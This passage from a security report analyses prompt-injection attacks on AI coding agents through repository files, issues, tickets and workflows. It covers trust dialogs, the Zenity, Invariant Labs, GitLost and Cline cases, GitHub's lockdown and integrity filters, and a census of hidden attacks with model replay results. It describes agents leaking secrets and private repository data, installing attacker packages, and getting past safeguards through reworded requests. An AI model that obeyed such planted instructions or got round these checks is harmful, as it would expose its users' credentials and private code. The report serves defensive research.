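| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Trust |

For Claude Code, the project also had to include a settings file that approved its own servers in advance. Anthropic declined to treat this as a vulnerability, arguing that a user who trusts a folder consents to its whole configuration. Adversa AI accepts that Anthropic can draw the boundary there, but objects that the dialog doesn't show users what they are agreeing to. This is a good objection, because the dialog refers to executing files "here", while the server can reach the whole computer. Claude Code already ignores several less dangerous settings when they come from a project. It isn't clear whether a project's settings can still answer the MCP prompt for the user.

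### Cursor's default

Cursor is based on VS Code and includes Workspace Trust, but the feature is off by default. A VS Code task can be set to run when a folder opens. VS Code waits until the user trusts the folder before running such a task. Oasis Security's *Open Repo, Get Pwned (Cursor RCE)* (2025) showed that Cursor, with Workspace Trust off, ran the task immediately, with access to any keys and tokens on the user's computer.

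The default was already known. Imperva's *Cursor’s Magic Comes with a Catch* describes a project setting that could run an attacker's program when someone merely viewed a PHP file, and notes that a user had reported the problem on GitHub in November 2023. After Oasis published its findings, Cursor's maker promised new security guidance, but Help Net Security's *Default Cursor setting can be exploited to run malicious code* (2025) reports no mention of a new default.

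Workspace Trust was still off by default in Cursor in September 2026, according to Cursor's *Agent Security*. Cursor says it leaves the setting off because Restricted Mode breaks the AI features, and it advises people to open untrusted projects in a basic text editor instead. But Cursor's *Security and Privacy Hardening* recommends that organisations enforce Workspace Trust on their employees' computers. The two pages are consistent if Cursor expects security teams to accept an inconvenience that individual users would not, though individual users are also less likely than security teams to know that the setting exists.

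Cursor's separate command-line agent does ask users whether they trust a workspace. In *--trust for interactive cursor-agent (or auto-trust new workspaces in CLI)*, a user who works in many folders requested a way to trust everything under the home directory, which would remove most of the protection.

### Settings that took effect too early

A trust prompt works only if the program waits for the answer. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes three flaws that researchers at the security company Check Point found in Claude Code. All three involved settings files that a project can include.

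In the first flaw, Claude Code waited for the user to accept the trust dialog but then ran the project's hooks without asking again. The dialog mentioned executing files "with your permission", so a user could reasonably expect another prompt before any command ran. Anthropic responded in August 2025 with a clearer warning.

The second took effect before the user consented. Donenfeld and Vanunu wrote a settings file that approved the project's own MCP servers, one of which opened the calculator as a harmless test. The calculator appeared on top of the trust dialog before the user had answered it. Anthropic fixed this in September 2025 by delaying the servers until the user answers.

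In the third, a project could change the address where Claude Code sent its requests. Claude Code made several requests before the user had consented, and each contained the user's API key, so an attacker's server could collect the key. The key could also give access to files the user's team had stored with Anthropic. Since December 2025, Claude Code has waited for the user's consent before sending anything.

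Those early requests also appeared to include the project's file names and recent commit messages. If so, the model received text from the project before the user had decided whether to trust it, even when no attacker was involved.

Anthropic fixed a fourth flaw in March 2026. Adversa AI reports that a project could set a permission mode that made Claude Code skip the trust dialog. Adversa AI also reports that version 2.1 replaced the improved warning about MCP servers with the general question that users see now, so Anthropic appears to have undone part of an earlier fix.

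Crosley (2026) attributes two bypasses of the dialog within 37 days to Claude Code's loading order, and proposes a single rule, "interpret no workspace byte until the path is trusted." This rule is easier to check than a growing list of forbidden settings. Taken literally, it would also forbid Gemini CLI's scan, which has to read a project's configuration to describe it. A scan that only parses the files and can't act on them seems a reasonable exception, because otherwise the user has to answer the dialog without knowing what the project contains.

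### Where the comparison with editors breaks down

Asking users whether they trust a project before it first opens stops a real attack. Someone who clones a malicious project can browse it in VS Code without running its tasks, even if nothing has recognised the project as malicious. Adversa and Check Point found faults in how agents ask about trust, but no evidence that agents should stop asking.

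Workspace trust in an editor controls whether code in the folder may run, and the editor's developers can list the features that run code and turn them off. A coding agent also needs a way to determine which text may direct it, and nearly everything it reads is text. Microsoft acknowledges that an agent could pull any file into its context, so VS Code turns agents off completely in Restricted Mode. Snowflake's coding app does the same and, according to its *Security* page, also withholds AGENTS.md until the user trusts the folder. In both programs, trusting the folder covers all the instructions in it, whether a maintainer or a stranger wrote them.

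The maintainer of the date-parsing library, for example, trusts the project's folder in March, which is sensible because the project is hers. In June she checks out an outsider's pull request to review it. The folder's path hasn't changed, so her agent doesn't ask again, even if the outsider has edited CLAUDE.md. In July she asks the agent to fix an issue. The agent fetches the issue from GitHub, and the tests print messages from installed packages. Her decision in March applied to the folder, which doesn't contain the issue.

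Files in a trusted folder can also change without a pull. The worms that rewrote settings for Claude Code and VS Code could do so in folders their victims already trusted. An agent can also change such files if an attacker misleads it. Docker's *Workspace trust* warns that an agent in a sandbox can edit Git hooks and editor tasks in the shared project folder, and that these may later run outside the sandbox. Docker advises users to review the agent's changes as they would a pull request from an untrusted contributor.

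Claude Code still checks actions after a user first opens and trusts a folder. In manual mode, it asks before running most commands. In auto mode, now the usual starting mode in a terminal, a second model checks actions and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. These checks can catch a harmful command whatever text prompted it, but like tool restrictions, they can't catch a misleading review.

An unattended workflow has nobody to answer a trust prompt. Anthropic documents that Claude Code skips the trust check when it runs non-interactively, and Mistral AI says that its agent, Vibe, never shows a trust prompt in that mode. Gemini CLI used to trust every folder automatically in such runs. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) gives the maximum severity score of 10 to the combination of that behaviour and a flaw in how the agent limited its tools, because a malicious pull request could run code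 on the project's runner.

Since version 0.39.1, Gemini CLI has stopped with an error unless the workflow declares the folder trusted. This prevents accidents, but a maintainer who adds the declaration trusts every future pull request in advance. Anthropic's GitHub action restores some of the project's own files, which doesn't require anyone to decide whether to trust the folder.

### Trust in a folder or in exact content

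An agent could use direnv's method for the files that its harness loads automatically. It would hash each settings and instruction file and load only those whose hashes match ones the user has approved.

| Event | Trust in a folder | Trust in exact content |
|---|---|---|
| First opening | Asks | Asks |
| A pull changes the agent's settings | Doesn't ask | Asks |
| The user checks out a fork with an edited CLAUDE.md | Doesn't ask | Asks |
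| A worm edits a settings file | Doesn't ask | Asks, unless the worm can also edit the list of approvals |
| A script changes, but the settings file that calls it doesn't | Doesn't ask | Doesn't ask, unless the digest covers the script |
| The agent fetches a new issue | Doesn't ask | Would have to ask every time |

Cursor used to ask users to approve an MCP server only once. In 2025, Check Point found that a later commit could change the command for an approved server without triggering a new prompt. Cursor then began asking for approval again whenever the server's configuration entry changed.

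The main drawback of content trust is that developers would see more prompts. Suppose a developer works on 20 projects, each with five such files that change once a month. With folder trust, they would see 20 prompts in total. With content trust, they would see 100 a month, or 20 a month if the agent grouped each project's changes. People who are already tired of folder prompts would probably approve most of these without reading them. Showing only the changed lines would help, since a new command is easier to notice in a two-line change than in a whole settings file.

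A digest also covers only the file it was calculated from. A direnv script can load a second script that direnv doesn't check, and an approved AGENTS.md can tell the agent to follow a contribution guide that somebody edits later. In Hall and Engelbrecht's demonstration, the harmful command was in a DNS record, so every file could have matched its approved digest.

Content trust therefore suits the few powerful files that rarely change, such as hooks, MCP definitions and instruction files. It doesn't suit issues or test output, which are new almost every time. Some settings may suit neither method. Adversa AI recommends that Claude Code never accept a setting that approves MCP servers if it comes from a project, only if it comes from the user's or organisation's configuration. A team would then have to set up its shared tools on each computer, but a cloned repository could no longer approve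 its own MCP servers.

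## Public projects and private corporate repositories

Strangers can't open issues in a private repository, comment there or propose changes from a fork. But private repositories still contain text from people outside the company, and an agent working in one often has access to more that an attacker would want to steal. A company may also let one agent read both its public and private projects, which gives strangers an indirect route to the private ones.

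### What changes when a repository is private

GitHub uses the same roles in public and private corporate repositories, but different people hold them. By default, every member of an organisation has the read role on all of its repositories, which is enough to open issues and write comments. In a large company, those members can include thousands of employees who never work on the code.

| | Public repository | Private repository |
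|---|---|---|
| Who can write issues and comments | Anyone with an account | Organisation members and invited collaborators |
| Who the authors are | Often people known only by a username | Usually employees or contractors the company can identify |
| Who can make a fork | Anyone with an account | Nobody, by default, in a new organisation |
| Workflows for pull requests from forks | Run without the project's secrets | Don't run unless an administrator allows them |
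| What an agent might expose | API keys and publishing credentials | The source code itself, and often keys to internal systems |
| Review before merging | Optional | Optional |

Private corporate repositories usually have forking disabled, so employees tend to push their branches to the repository itself. A `pull_request` workflow that starts from one of these branches can use the secrets that GitHub withholds from forks. An employee with write access could steal those secrets by changing the workflow file, so prompt injection gives them little more. Prompt injection matters more for an employee with only read access, who can't change the workflow but can write an issue that the agent reads.

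Being able to identify authors discourages deliberate attacks and helps an investigation afterwards. However, an employee may have pasted in somebody else's words.

Nobody appears to have compared how closely people check the text that agents read in public projects and in private corporate repositories. The studies of code review at Cisco and Google covered changes to code, not issues or comments, and only one or two people may read an issue in a private repository.

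### How outsiders' words get in

Suppose a company keeps the code for its invoicing software in a private repository. Its agents might read text from all of these people:

| Route | Who may have written the words | Whose name appears on them |
|---|---|---|
| Customer ticket that someone copies into an issue | Anyone who can contact support | A support employee or an integration |
| Error report | Anyone who can send data to the live service | The monitoring service |
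| Pull request from an update bot | Contributors to the upstream package | The bot |
| Upstream code | The package's authors | Often nobody, or the employee who copied it in |
| Contractor's comment | The contractor | The contractor |
| Comment from a stolen account | The attacker | The employee |

Only the contractor's name is reliable here, and even a contractor may paste in a client's email. Malware can also act through an employee's account, as the SANDWORM_MODE worm did. A developer's computer may also hold private projects alongside public ones.

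Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, published in August 2025, describes how a support request could reach Cursor:

1. An attacker sends an email to a company's support address.
2. Zendesk, a customer support service, makes a ticket from it.
3. An integration copies the ticket into Jira, where developers keep track of their work.
4. A developer asks Cursor to handle the ticket, which Cursor fetches through a Jira MCP server.
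5. Cursor follows the instructions in the ticket, using its access to the developer's files.

The tests Zenity describes began with the Jira ticket. In the first, Cursor was in auto-run mode, which lets it act without asking for approval. It refused a direct request for API keys, but when Zenity replaced "API keys" with a harmless word, it found a login token in the repository and leaked it. Zenity sent secrets out through web requests and comments on the Jira ticket. If a company synchronises Jira and Zendesk in both directions, such a comment could reach the person who sent the email.

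The second test targeted dummy cloud credentials elsewhere on the developer's computer. Cursor refused several attempts, but searched for the credentials when given a ticket that described them indirectly and presented the search as troubleshooting. Cursor's External-File Protection setting was on but didn't prevent it from reading the files. Zenity had turned off auto-run as a precaution, so Cursor prepared the leak but didn't complete it.

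Cursor told Zenity that this was a known issue. It recommended connecting only to MCP servers that access trusted content and listing sensitive files in `.cursorignore`. The first recommendation is hard to apply here because a developer might reasonably trust the company's own Jira. Zenity doesn't give a success rate for either attack.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of 'Living off AI' Attacks* describes a similar demonstration by Cato Networks, in which the malicious ticket came through Jira Service Management, Atlassian's support desk product.

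A ticket can also start an agent without a developer. GitHub Agentic Workflows runs coding agents in GitHub Actions from instructions written in Markdown. In its FAQ, GitHub explains how a new Jira issue can trigger a workflow and pass it the issue's summary. The summary doesn't carry GitHub's author association label, so the workflow can't use that label to check who wrote it.

### From a public issue to a private repository

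Suppose the invoicing company also has a public repository for a free client library, where an agent answers questions. Some answers depend on the private billing code, so the company has given the agent a token that can read all of the organisation's repositories.

An outsider can open a public issue that asks an ordinary question and also asks for a quote from a file in the company's private billing repository. A coding agent with access to both repositories can fetch the file and post it in a public reply. The agent is then a "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its own access on behalf of someone who lacks it.

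In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison calls the three conditions for this attack the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out. Removing any one of them prevents the leak.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* demonstrated such an attack in May 2025. The user had connected Anthropic's Claude Desktop app to GitHub's official MCP server, with access to public and private repositories. One public repository contained a small Pacman game.

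The attacker opened an issue there asking for more recognition for the game's author, based on information from the author's other repositories. When the user asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues, it read the private repositories and opened a public pull request that revealed the names of private projects and the user's salary and plan to move to South America.

By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call, which gives the user a chance to stop the attack. Invariant says many people choose "Always Allow" instead and stop watching what the agent does.

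Invariant argues that GitHub can't fix the problem in the MCP server alone, because the server's code isn't at fault. It recommends giving agents access only to the repositories they need, monitoring their tool calls and enforcing a rule that an agent can use only one repository per session. Rewording the malicious issue wouldn't get around that rule, which doesn't depend on the text. But the rule would also prevent legitimate work across repositories, such as answering questions about the invoicing company's client library. Invariant makes software that enforces such rules.

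In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that its hosted MCP server would scan tool calls in public repositories for secrets such as passwords and keys. The server blocks a call that contains one, though users can generally override the block. The scan wouldn't have stopped the Pacman leak, because a salary doesn't look like a credential.

### GitLost

Levi's *GitLost* describes an attack on GitHub Agentic Workflows. The security company Noma published the attack on July 6, 2026. The workflow started when an issue was assigned. The agent read the issue's title and body, and it could post comments and read other repositories in the organisation, including private ones.

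The malicious issue looked like a request from a vice president of sales after a customer meeting. An automation assigned the issue, which started the agent. The agent fetched the README files of a public and a private repository and posted them in a public comment. GitHub had safeguards against this, but after repeated attempts, Levi found a small change in wording that got past them.

| | Invariant Labs | Noma |
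|---|---|---|
| Agent | Claude Desktop with GitHub's MCP server | GitHub Agentic Workflows |
| What started it | The user asked about open issues | An automation assigned the issue |
| Access that allowed the leak | The user's private repositories | Other repositories in the organisation |
| Human check | Approval of each tool call, unless the user turned it off | None |
| How the data got out | Public pull request | Public comment |
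| What leaked | Personal details and project names | A private README |

According to Levi, an attacker only had to open an issue and wait. That is true for a workflow with these permissions, but GitHub doesn't grant them by default. As its FAQ explains, an agentic workflow needs a personal access token to read other repositories, so someone has to create the token and add it to the workflow.

The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that no code fix existed in early July, and that GitHub hadn't added a documentation note Noma had proposed about sharing keys between repositories. Kiteworks' *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word* says GitHub updated its documentation after the disclosure, but that Noma still considers the design flawed.

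Companies can reduce the risk without waiting for a fix. Swiss IT Magazine's *GitLost* relays Noma's advice, which includes giving agents as few permissions as possible and limiting what they can post publicly. In Agentic Workflows, a project can do both by leaving out the token for other repositories and requiring a person to approve the agent's output before GitHub posts it. GitHub also removes secrets from that output automatically, but an ordinary README could contain confidential plans that such a filter would not recognise as secrets.

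GitHub has since made Agentic Workflows generally available. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that the system's protections don't cover direct write permissions or custom jobs, so the protections depend on how each author configures the workflow.

### Lockdown mode

In December 2025, GitHub (2025) announced lockdown mode, which makes the MCP server hide content in public repositories written by anyone without push access. This would have hidden the malicious Pacman issue from Claude, assuming the attacker had no such access. GitHub also began filtering out text hidden in the markup of code blocks. Its example is a hidden request for a list of the user's private repositories.

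Lockdown mode doesn't change what an agent reads in private repositories, according to GitHub documentation quoted in Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026). Classmethod also tested the mode on two issues in a public repository where the tester didn't have push access. The server returned neither issue, although the tester believed one issue's author had push access. The error messages showed that the tester's token couldn't look up the authors' permissions. Lockdown mode therefore seems better suited to maintainers working on their own projects than to developers reading someone else's.

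Maintainers also can't use it for work that depends on outsiders' text. GitHub's guidance lists sorting issues and detecting spam as safe reasons to turn it off, as long as the workflow has other controls.

### Integrity levels

Agentic Workflows has a more detailed filter, which gives each item an integrity level. From most to least trusted, GitHub defines these levels:

| Level | What qualifies |
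|---|---|
| merged | Merged pull requests and commits on the default branch |
| approved | Content from owners, members, collaborators, trusted bots and listed users; pull requests from a public repository's own branches; everything in private repositories |
| unapproved | Content from contributors and first-time contributors |
| none | Content from people with no history on GitHub or no association with the repository |
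| blocked | Content from users the project has blocked |

A workflow sets a minimum level, and a gateway removes anything lower from the results of GitHub tool calls before the model sees them. The default minimum in public repositories is "approved", which should remove a stranger's issue if the agent fetches it with a tool. The gateway doesn't check text that a workflow inserts directly into the prompt. A workflow that sorts strangers' issues has to lower the minimum to "none" if the agent fetches them with a tool.

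Private repositories and internal ones, which are open to everyone in a company's GitHub enterprise, have no default minimum level. Setting the minimum to "approved" has little effect in a private repository, because GitHub already counts everything there as approved on the grounds that only collaborators have access. As a result, a customer's email pasted into a private issue gets the same level as a comment from the lead developer.

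In a private repository, the filter treats a contractor's comments as approved by default. In a public repository, if GitHub labels the contractor as a contributor, the filter treats their comments as approved only if they are on the workflow's list of trusted users.

A company can make exceptions with refusal labels, which lower an item's integrity level to "none". For example, its Jira integration could add one to every GitHub issue it creates from a customer's ticket. A workflow with a minimum integrity level of "approved" would then hide the issue from the agent until an employee checked it and removed the label. This delays the agent's work on customer bugs, and the check helps only if the employee notices any malicious instructions.

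### Keeping private data out of public replies

An author filter controls what an agent reads but not where it sends that information. GitHub Next explains that integrity levels are based on decentralised information flow control, a security model that can cover both. In this model, each agent *A* and resource *R* has a set of secrecy tags *S*, which show what private sources the information came from, and a set of integrity tags *I*, which show how far to trust it. Two rules apply:

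- *A* can read *R* only if S(R) ⊆ S(A) and I(R) ⊇ I(A)
- *A* can write to *R* only if S(R) ⊇ S(A) and I(R) ⊆ I(A)

To read the invoicing company's billing code, the agent must have that repository's secrecy tag, so S(A) = {billing}. The public issue has no secrecy tags, so S(R) = ∅. Since S(R) lacks the billing tag, the agent can't post a comment there, whatever instructions the issue contains.

This rule would have blocked the GitLost attack. But GitHub Next says that Agentic Workflows tracks private data and doesn't yet prevent leaks, so integrity filtering can't stop a leak from one repository to another. Enforcing the rule would also block harmless answers, because an agent with the billing tag couldn't write any public comment. The company might need an employee to approve each comment.

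Agents have already published private material on a large scale. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the screenshots came from more than 300 organisations and included billing records. A secrecy rule could block such leaks if the harness recorded which private system each image came from.

### Is private content trustworthy enough?

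One view, reflected in GitHub's filters, is that membership makes the content of a private repository reasonably trustworthy. The company chose the people who can write there, can usually identify them and can remove their access. Many of them could damage the code without an agent. Filtering out their comments would also make an agent much less useful, because it couldn't read colleagues' instructions.

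The opposing view is that private repositories need as much caution as public ones, because a successful attack on them may do more damage. Microsoft advises treating a workflow as high-risk if it processes untrusted GitHub content and has access to secrets, file-reading tools or external communication. A private workflow that reads customer tickets could meet that description. GitHub's decision to keep secrets away from agents in Agentic Workflows also fits this view.

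Expected losses depend on both the number of attacks and the damage each one does:

expected loss = number of attempts × chance of success × average damage

Suppose a private repository faces one-hundredth as many attacks as a public one, and each attack is equally likely to succeed. The two repositories have the same expected loss if a successful attack on the private one does 100 times as much damage. Nobody has published the figures needed to make this comparison for real repositories.

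The first view is convincing for comments that employees write themselves. It is much weaker for tickets, error reports and upstream text, because the company doesn't choose who writes them. A company could reasonably let its agents read employees' comments without a filter and still limit the agents' tokens and public replies as strictly as a public project would.

The large measurements, including those by Wang and colleagues and by Nakibly and Babo, cover only public repositories, so they don't settle the question. Outside researchers can't search private repositories in the same way, and companies may not report failed attacks.

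GitHub's filter logs each item it removes, but private repositories have no minimum by default, so the logs would contain little about them. The most useful missing figures are how many private repositories let agents read customer tickets, how many agents can both read private code and post publicly, and how often attackers try to exploit either kind of access. GitHub could estimate the second figure from workflow settings and token permissions without reading any company's code.

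## How often attackers use these inputs

Most of the attacks described so far are demonstrations by researchers, which can't show how often attackers target real projects. The first large count, Nakibly and Babo's November 2026 census, covers 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments on GitHub, along with the READMEs of two million projects. In the issues and pull requests, they found 43 hidden attacks on AI agents, about one for every 3.3 million items searched.

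### From 142.7 million items to 2,281

About 95.1 million of the items are issues and pull requests, including every public one created between June and September 2026. The other 47.6 million come from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity, and go back to August 2025. They include comments and reviews, but the archive has large gaps. In August 2026 it held only about 2% as many issues as the researchers' collection, and it has had no pull request descriptions since October 2025.

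Nakibly and Babo first searched one month of data for 3,721 phrases typical of prompt injection. After they removed text from repository owners and review tools, 123 candidates remained, and 116 of those were false alarms. In 53 of the false alarms, the phrase was ordinary English, such as "return exactly". Another 29 were vulnerability reports or security discussions that quoted attacks, and 12 were tests of filters. Keyword searches also miss attacks that use different wording or other languages.

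They therefore searched for any hidden text, regardless of its content. Their program extracted HTML comments from issues, pull requests and comments, and discarded the markers that common bots leave. A language model and then a stronger one examined the rest.

| Step | Items left |
|---|---|
| All items searched | 142,716,078 |
| Items with hidden text | 4,902,477 |
| Flagged by the first model | 34,448 |
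| Kept by the second model | 13,141 |
| Left after removing items with only template text | 5,251 |
| Confirmed by manual review | 2,281 |

The template check removed 60% of what the second model had kept, because GitHub had copied that text from the projects' own templates. Without this check, one sentence in a busy project's template could have counted as hundreds of separate findings. To catch templates that had changed slightly, the researchers compared the sets of different words, A and B, in two passages. They treated the passages as the same text if

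|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| ≥ 0.85

For example, if two passages contain 20 different words between them and share 18, the result is 0.90, so they match.

Reviewers then read all 5,251 remaining items and found that the models were poor at recognising attacks. Of the 1,019 items the models had labelled as attacks, only 32 were. The models had labelled the other 11 real attacks as attempts to influence what an agent writes. A project that used these labels to block attacks would mostly have blocked harmless text and still let a quarter of the attacks through. Unlike the models, the reviewers could see the whole item and the author's history. But they didn't check the items the models had rejected, so the census may have missed some hidden attacks.

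### The 43 attacks

| Purpose of the hidden text | Issues | Pull requests | Comments and reviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating a project's own agents | 511 | 287 | 721 | 1,519 |
| Influencing what an agent writes | 89 | 260 | 25 | 374 |
| Restricting or exposing agents | 14 | 309 | 22 | 345 |
| Attacking someone else's agent | 39 | 4 | 0 | 43 |

Attacks made up only 2% of the findings. Much of the rest was mundane, such as 43 requests for an AI reviewer to write in Japanese. One project's template included an instruction for automated agents to add three robot emojis to the title of the pull request, which would show maintainers that a machine had written it.

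The attacks were usually in the body of an issue, often after a believable bug report. Twenty-four addressed a particular agent that the project ran, most often the one that sorted new issues. Nine named that agent's real tools or output fields, so the attackers had evidently read the workflow file.

Attackers most often tried to steal secrets, in 19 cases. In another 16 they tried to use the agent for a side task, and in eight they tried to forge its verdict. Microsoft's agent-framework project had an agent that checked new issues. An attacker used a hidden note to tell it that someone had already reviewed the issue and that it should output the values that would let the issue through.

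Blocking new accounts would have stopped few of these attacks. Of the 35 posted from accounts that still exist, half came from accounts at least 2.8 years old, and only two from accounts less than a month old. Some of the attackers may have been security researchers, because six attacks sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that an attack worked. Nakibly and Babo still counted these six attacks because those services can receive real secrets.

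One account posted 11 of the 43 attacks on a single day, all in its own repositories. These were the bait issues that told agents to star the account's projects. Without them, the rate falls to about one in 4.5 million.

On November 10, 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online with their hidden text intact. Eight had disappeared and one had changed. Seven of the eight were bait issues in repositories that their owner had deleted, so only one project attacked by an outsider seems to have removed the text. These counts exclude any attacks deleted before the researchers collected the data.

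### Markers that anyone could copy

Two-thirds of the findings (1,519) were messages from projects to their own agents. A model reads 986 of these as instructions, and a conventional program in the project's agent system reads the other 533. For example, a project called Chained hides a label in each issue, and a script uses the label to choose which Copilot agent gets the work.

Between June and September 2026, the rate of this practice in new issues and pull requests rose from 1.9 to 10.1 per million, and the number of projects doing it rose from 11 to 69. Attacks showed no clear trend over the same months.

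The messages are plain text in public threads, so anyone who can comment can post an identical one. In 10 projects, Nakibly and Babo found 47 markers that recorded an approval, a readiness to merge or a skipped check. An outsider who copied one might get an agent to treat unreviewed code as approved if the agent or script doesn't check who posted the marker. The researchers didn't examine whether such checks exist. They found no attack that copied a project's real markers. The forged note in agent-framework used a format that the attacker invented.

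### Hidden text in READMEs

About 5% of the two million READMEs contained hidden text, but only 107 projects had hidden text meant for AI agents.

| Technique | Projects with any hidden text | Projects with text for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| HTML comments | 88,983 | 105 |
| CSS hiding | 14,275 | 1 |
| Invisible Unicode | 1,777 | 1 |
| White LaTeX | 29 | 0 |
| Any technique | 102,355 | 107 |

Some projects used more than one technique, so the entries in the middle column add up to more than its total. The one invisible Unicode message was a request, written in tag characters, for AI systems to praise a contributor's commits.

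Four projects had attacks in their READMEs, but two were renamed copies of the others. One of the two original attacks was the encoded instruction to buy a digital token. The other told coding agents to download, start and train a model without asking the user for confirmation. Nakibly and Babo also checked 250,000 READMEs from projects created in October 2026 and found no attacks.

The census paper uses the README results to argue that it missed little by searching issues and pull requests only for HTML comments. This is weak evidence, because maintainers write READMEs, while outsiders write most of the attacks in issues. The census would have missed an issue with instructions in tag characters, like the one Rehberger used against Jules.

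### Replaying the attacks

To estimate whether the attacks could work, Nakibly and Babo gave each of the 43 items to five models. Each model acted as the kind of agent the attacker had targeted, with imitation tools that recorded its requests without carrying them out. They reran every item without the HTML comments and counted only the actions from the first run that the model didn't repeat.

| Model | Followed the attack | Gave no answer | Pointed out the attack |
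|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 16 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 22 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five models, followed four of the eight attempts to forge a verdict and four of the 19 attempts to steal secrets. Projects have good reason to choose a small model for a job that runs on every new issue, so Luna's result may be important despite its size. No model followed any of the attacks when the HTML comments were removed.

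Opus was safe in this test partly because it returned nothing for about half the items, which also left those issues unsorted. It still returned nothing for six items after the hidden text was removed.

The researchers collected one response per model for each item, so they couldn't see whether an attack would work on a second try or after several steps. A model that followed none of 43 independent attacks could still have a true failure rate of up to 8.2%, based on the same 95% interval as in the GitInject tests. The uncertainty is greater than that because the 11 bait issues were nearly identical. Nobody adapted the attacks to these models, but a determined attacker could test attacks on a copy of a project's public workflow. The researchers also wrote their own system prompts, and a real project's prompt or harness might make the agent safer or more vulnerable.

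### Why one in 3.3 million is misleading

Some projects receive more attacks than the average, which suggests that almost no project will ever receive one. Of the 43 attacks, 19 were on projects belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or the search software company Elastic. Gemini CLI alone received four: one in March 2026, two on the same day in July and one in August.

GitHub numbers a project's issues and pull requests in a single sequence, and the August attack was number 28,901. Gemini CLI had therefore received at most that many by then. At the average rate, it should have received

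28,901 / 3,300,000 ≈ 0.009 attacks

It received four attacks, or at least one in every 7,225 items, which is more than 450 times the average rate. No other repository in the census received as many, but some had higher rates. Elastic's ecs repository, for example, received two among at most 2,699 issues and pull requests. These rates come from projects that attackers chose, so they aren't typical of well-known projects. But they do show that the average rate is a poor guide for a project whose agent is worth attacking.

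Most of the 142.7 million items probably never reached a vulnerable agent. SC Media reports that Novee Security found more than 100 public repositories with workflows similar to the ones it attacked. A maintainer of one of these repositories would learn more from the number of attacks on similar projects than from an average across GitHub.

### The Cline compromise

Cline is an open-source coding agent with its own command-line program, which users install from npm. In December 2025, its maintainers added a workflow in which Claude sorted new issues. Rizwan (2026), in *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account of what followed, explains that any GitHub user could start the workflow and that Claude could run shell commands. Adnan Khan's *Clinejection*, by the security researcher who found the flaw, traces the route from an issue to a published package:

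1. An attacker opens an issue with a title that resembles an error message and says that Claude needs to install a helper package. GitHub inserts the title into Claude's prompt.
2. Claude installs the package, and its installation script runs the attacker's code on the runner.
3. The code can't push changes to the project, but it can write to the cache that all of the project's workflows share. It fills the cache until GitHub deletes the genuine files, then puts altered ones in their place.
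4. The nightly release workflow loads the altered files, which run with access to the project's publishing tokens.
5. The attacker takes the npm token and publishes a new version of Cline. Nightly and ordinary releases share one npm package, so the token works for both.

Khan tested the first two steps in a copy of the repository, using Claude Opus 4.5. The model installed the package in every attempt, but he doesn't say how many attempts he made. In the Gray Swan competition, only 0.5% of attempts against the same model succeeded. The kind of request may explain some of the difference, since installing a missing tool is a normal part of an agent's work.

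| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 21, 2025 | Cline adds the workflow |
| January 1, 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately and gets no substantive reply |
| January 31 to February 3 | The nightly release workflow fails in ways that suggest someone has altered the cache |
| February 9 | Khan publishes his findings; Cline removes the workflow within 30 minutes but deletes the wrong npm token |
| February 10 | Someone emails Khan anonymously, claiming to have working npm and OpenVSX tokens |
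| February 11 | Cline tells Khan that it has replaced all its publishing tokens |
| February 17 | Someone uses the old npm token to publish version 2.3.0 |

Version 2.3.0 was available for about eight hours. Apart from the version number, its only change was a script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program that users hadn't asked for. The intruder could have used the same token to publish malware. Rizwan says the intruder took no user data and didn't alter Cline's editor extensions.

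The intruder probably got in through an issue title. Khan calls the issue workflow the most obvious path but says it is unclear whether the intruder used it, and neither he nor Rizwan identifies a malicious issue. Cline has since removed its AI issue sorting, stopped using the cache in release workflows and replaced its long-lived npm tokens.

Nakibly and Babo's census counts only hidden text, so its total would not include the Cline attack even if someone found the issue. The attack's instructions would have been in the issue's visible title.

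### The September 2026 campaign

On September 1, 2026, someone posted 83 malicious issues, pull requests and comments in 61 public repositories within about 45 minutes. The targets included Homebrew, which installs software on Macs, and Trivy, a security scanner. Researchers at Radware, where Nakibly and Babo work, discovered the campaign. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) summarises a report about it in The Register.

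Each post hid a shell command in an HTML comment. The command was meant to collect the runner's environment variables and send them to the attacker. The attack relied on script injection, so it did not need an AI model to read or follow the command.

Radware found evidence that the command ran in two cases, but couldn't establish whether the attacker had changed any code. The flaw is common. Datadog Security Labs found that 38% of organisations had a workflow that was open to script injection or used a dangerous trigger.

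The posts came from 74 accounts, many of which had a genuine development history, so the attacker had probably stolen them. Radware suspects that one person was responsible. If so, that person posted nearly twice as many malicious items in an hour as the census found in about a year. The census excludes attacks aimed only at a shell, so the campaign doesn't change its rate. But the attacker used the same hiding place and trigger as most of the attacks on agents, and could have posted instructions for a model just as quickly. A project could therefore receive many attacks within a few hours even if the yearly average is low.

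Attackers who already have write access work on a much larger scale. Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026) describes a November 2026 campaign that used 4,837 stolen accounts to open test pull requests in 61,764 repositories. Malware ran in more than 1,800 of those repositories. The stolen accounts let the attacker push malware directly, without relying on an agent.

### What nobody has counted

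No comparable count exists for attacks in visible text, although several successful demonstrations used visible text, including those against Cline's workflow and the Pacman repository. The 116 false alarms showed that a keyword search can't provide a reliable count. Someone would have to judge each request by who made it and what it would do, across millions of ordinary issues that also contain requests.

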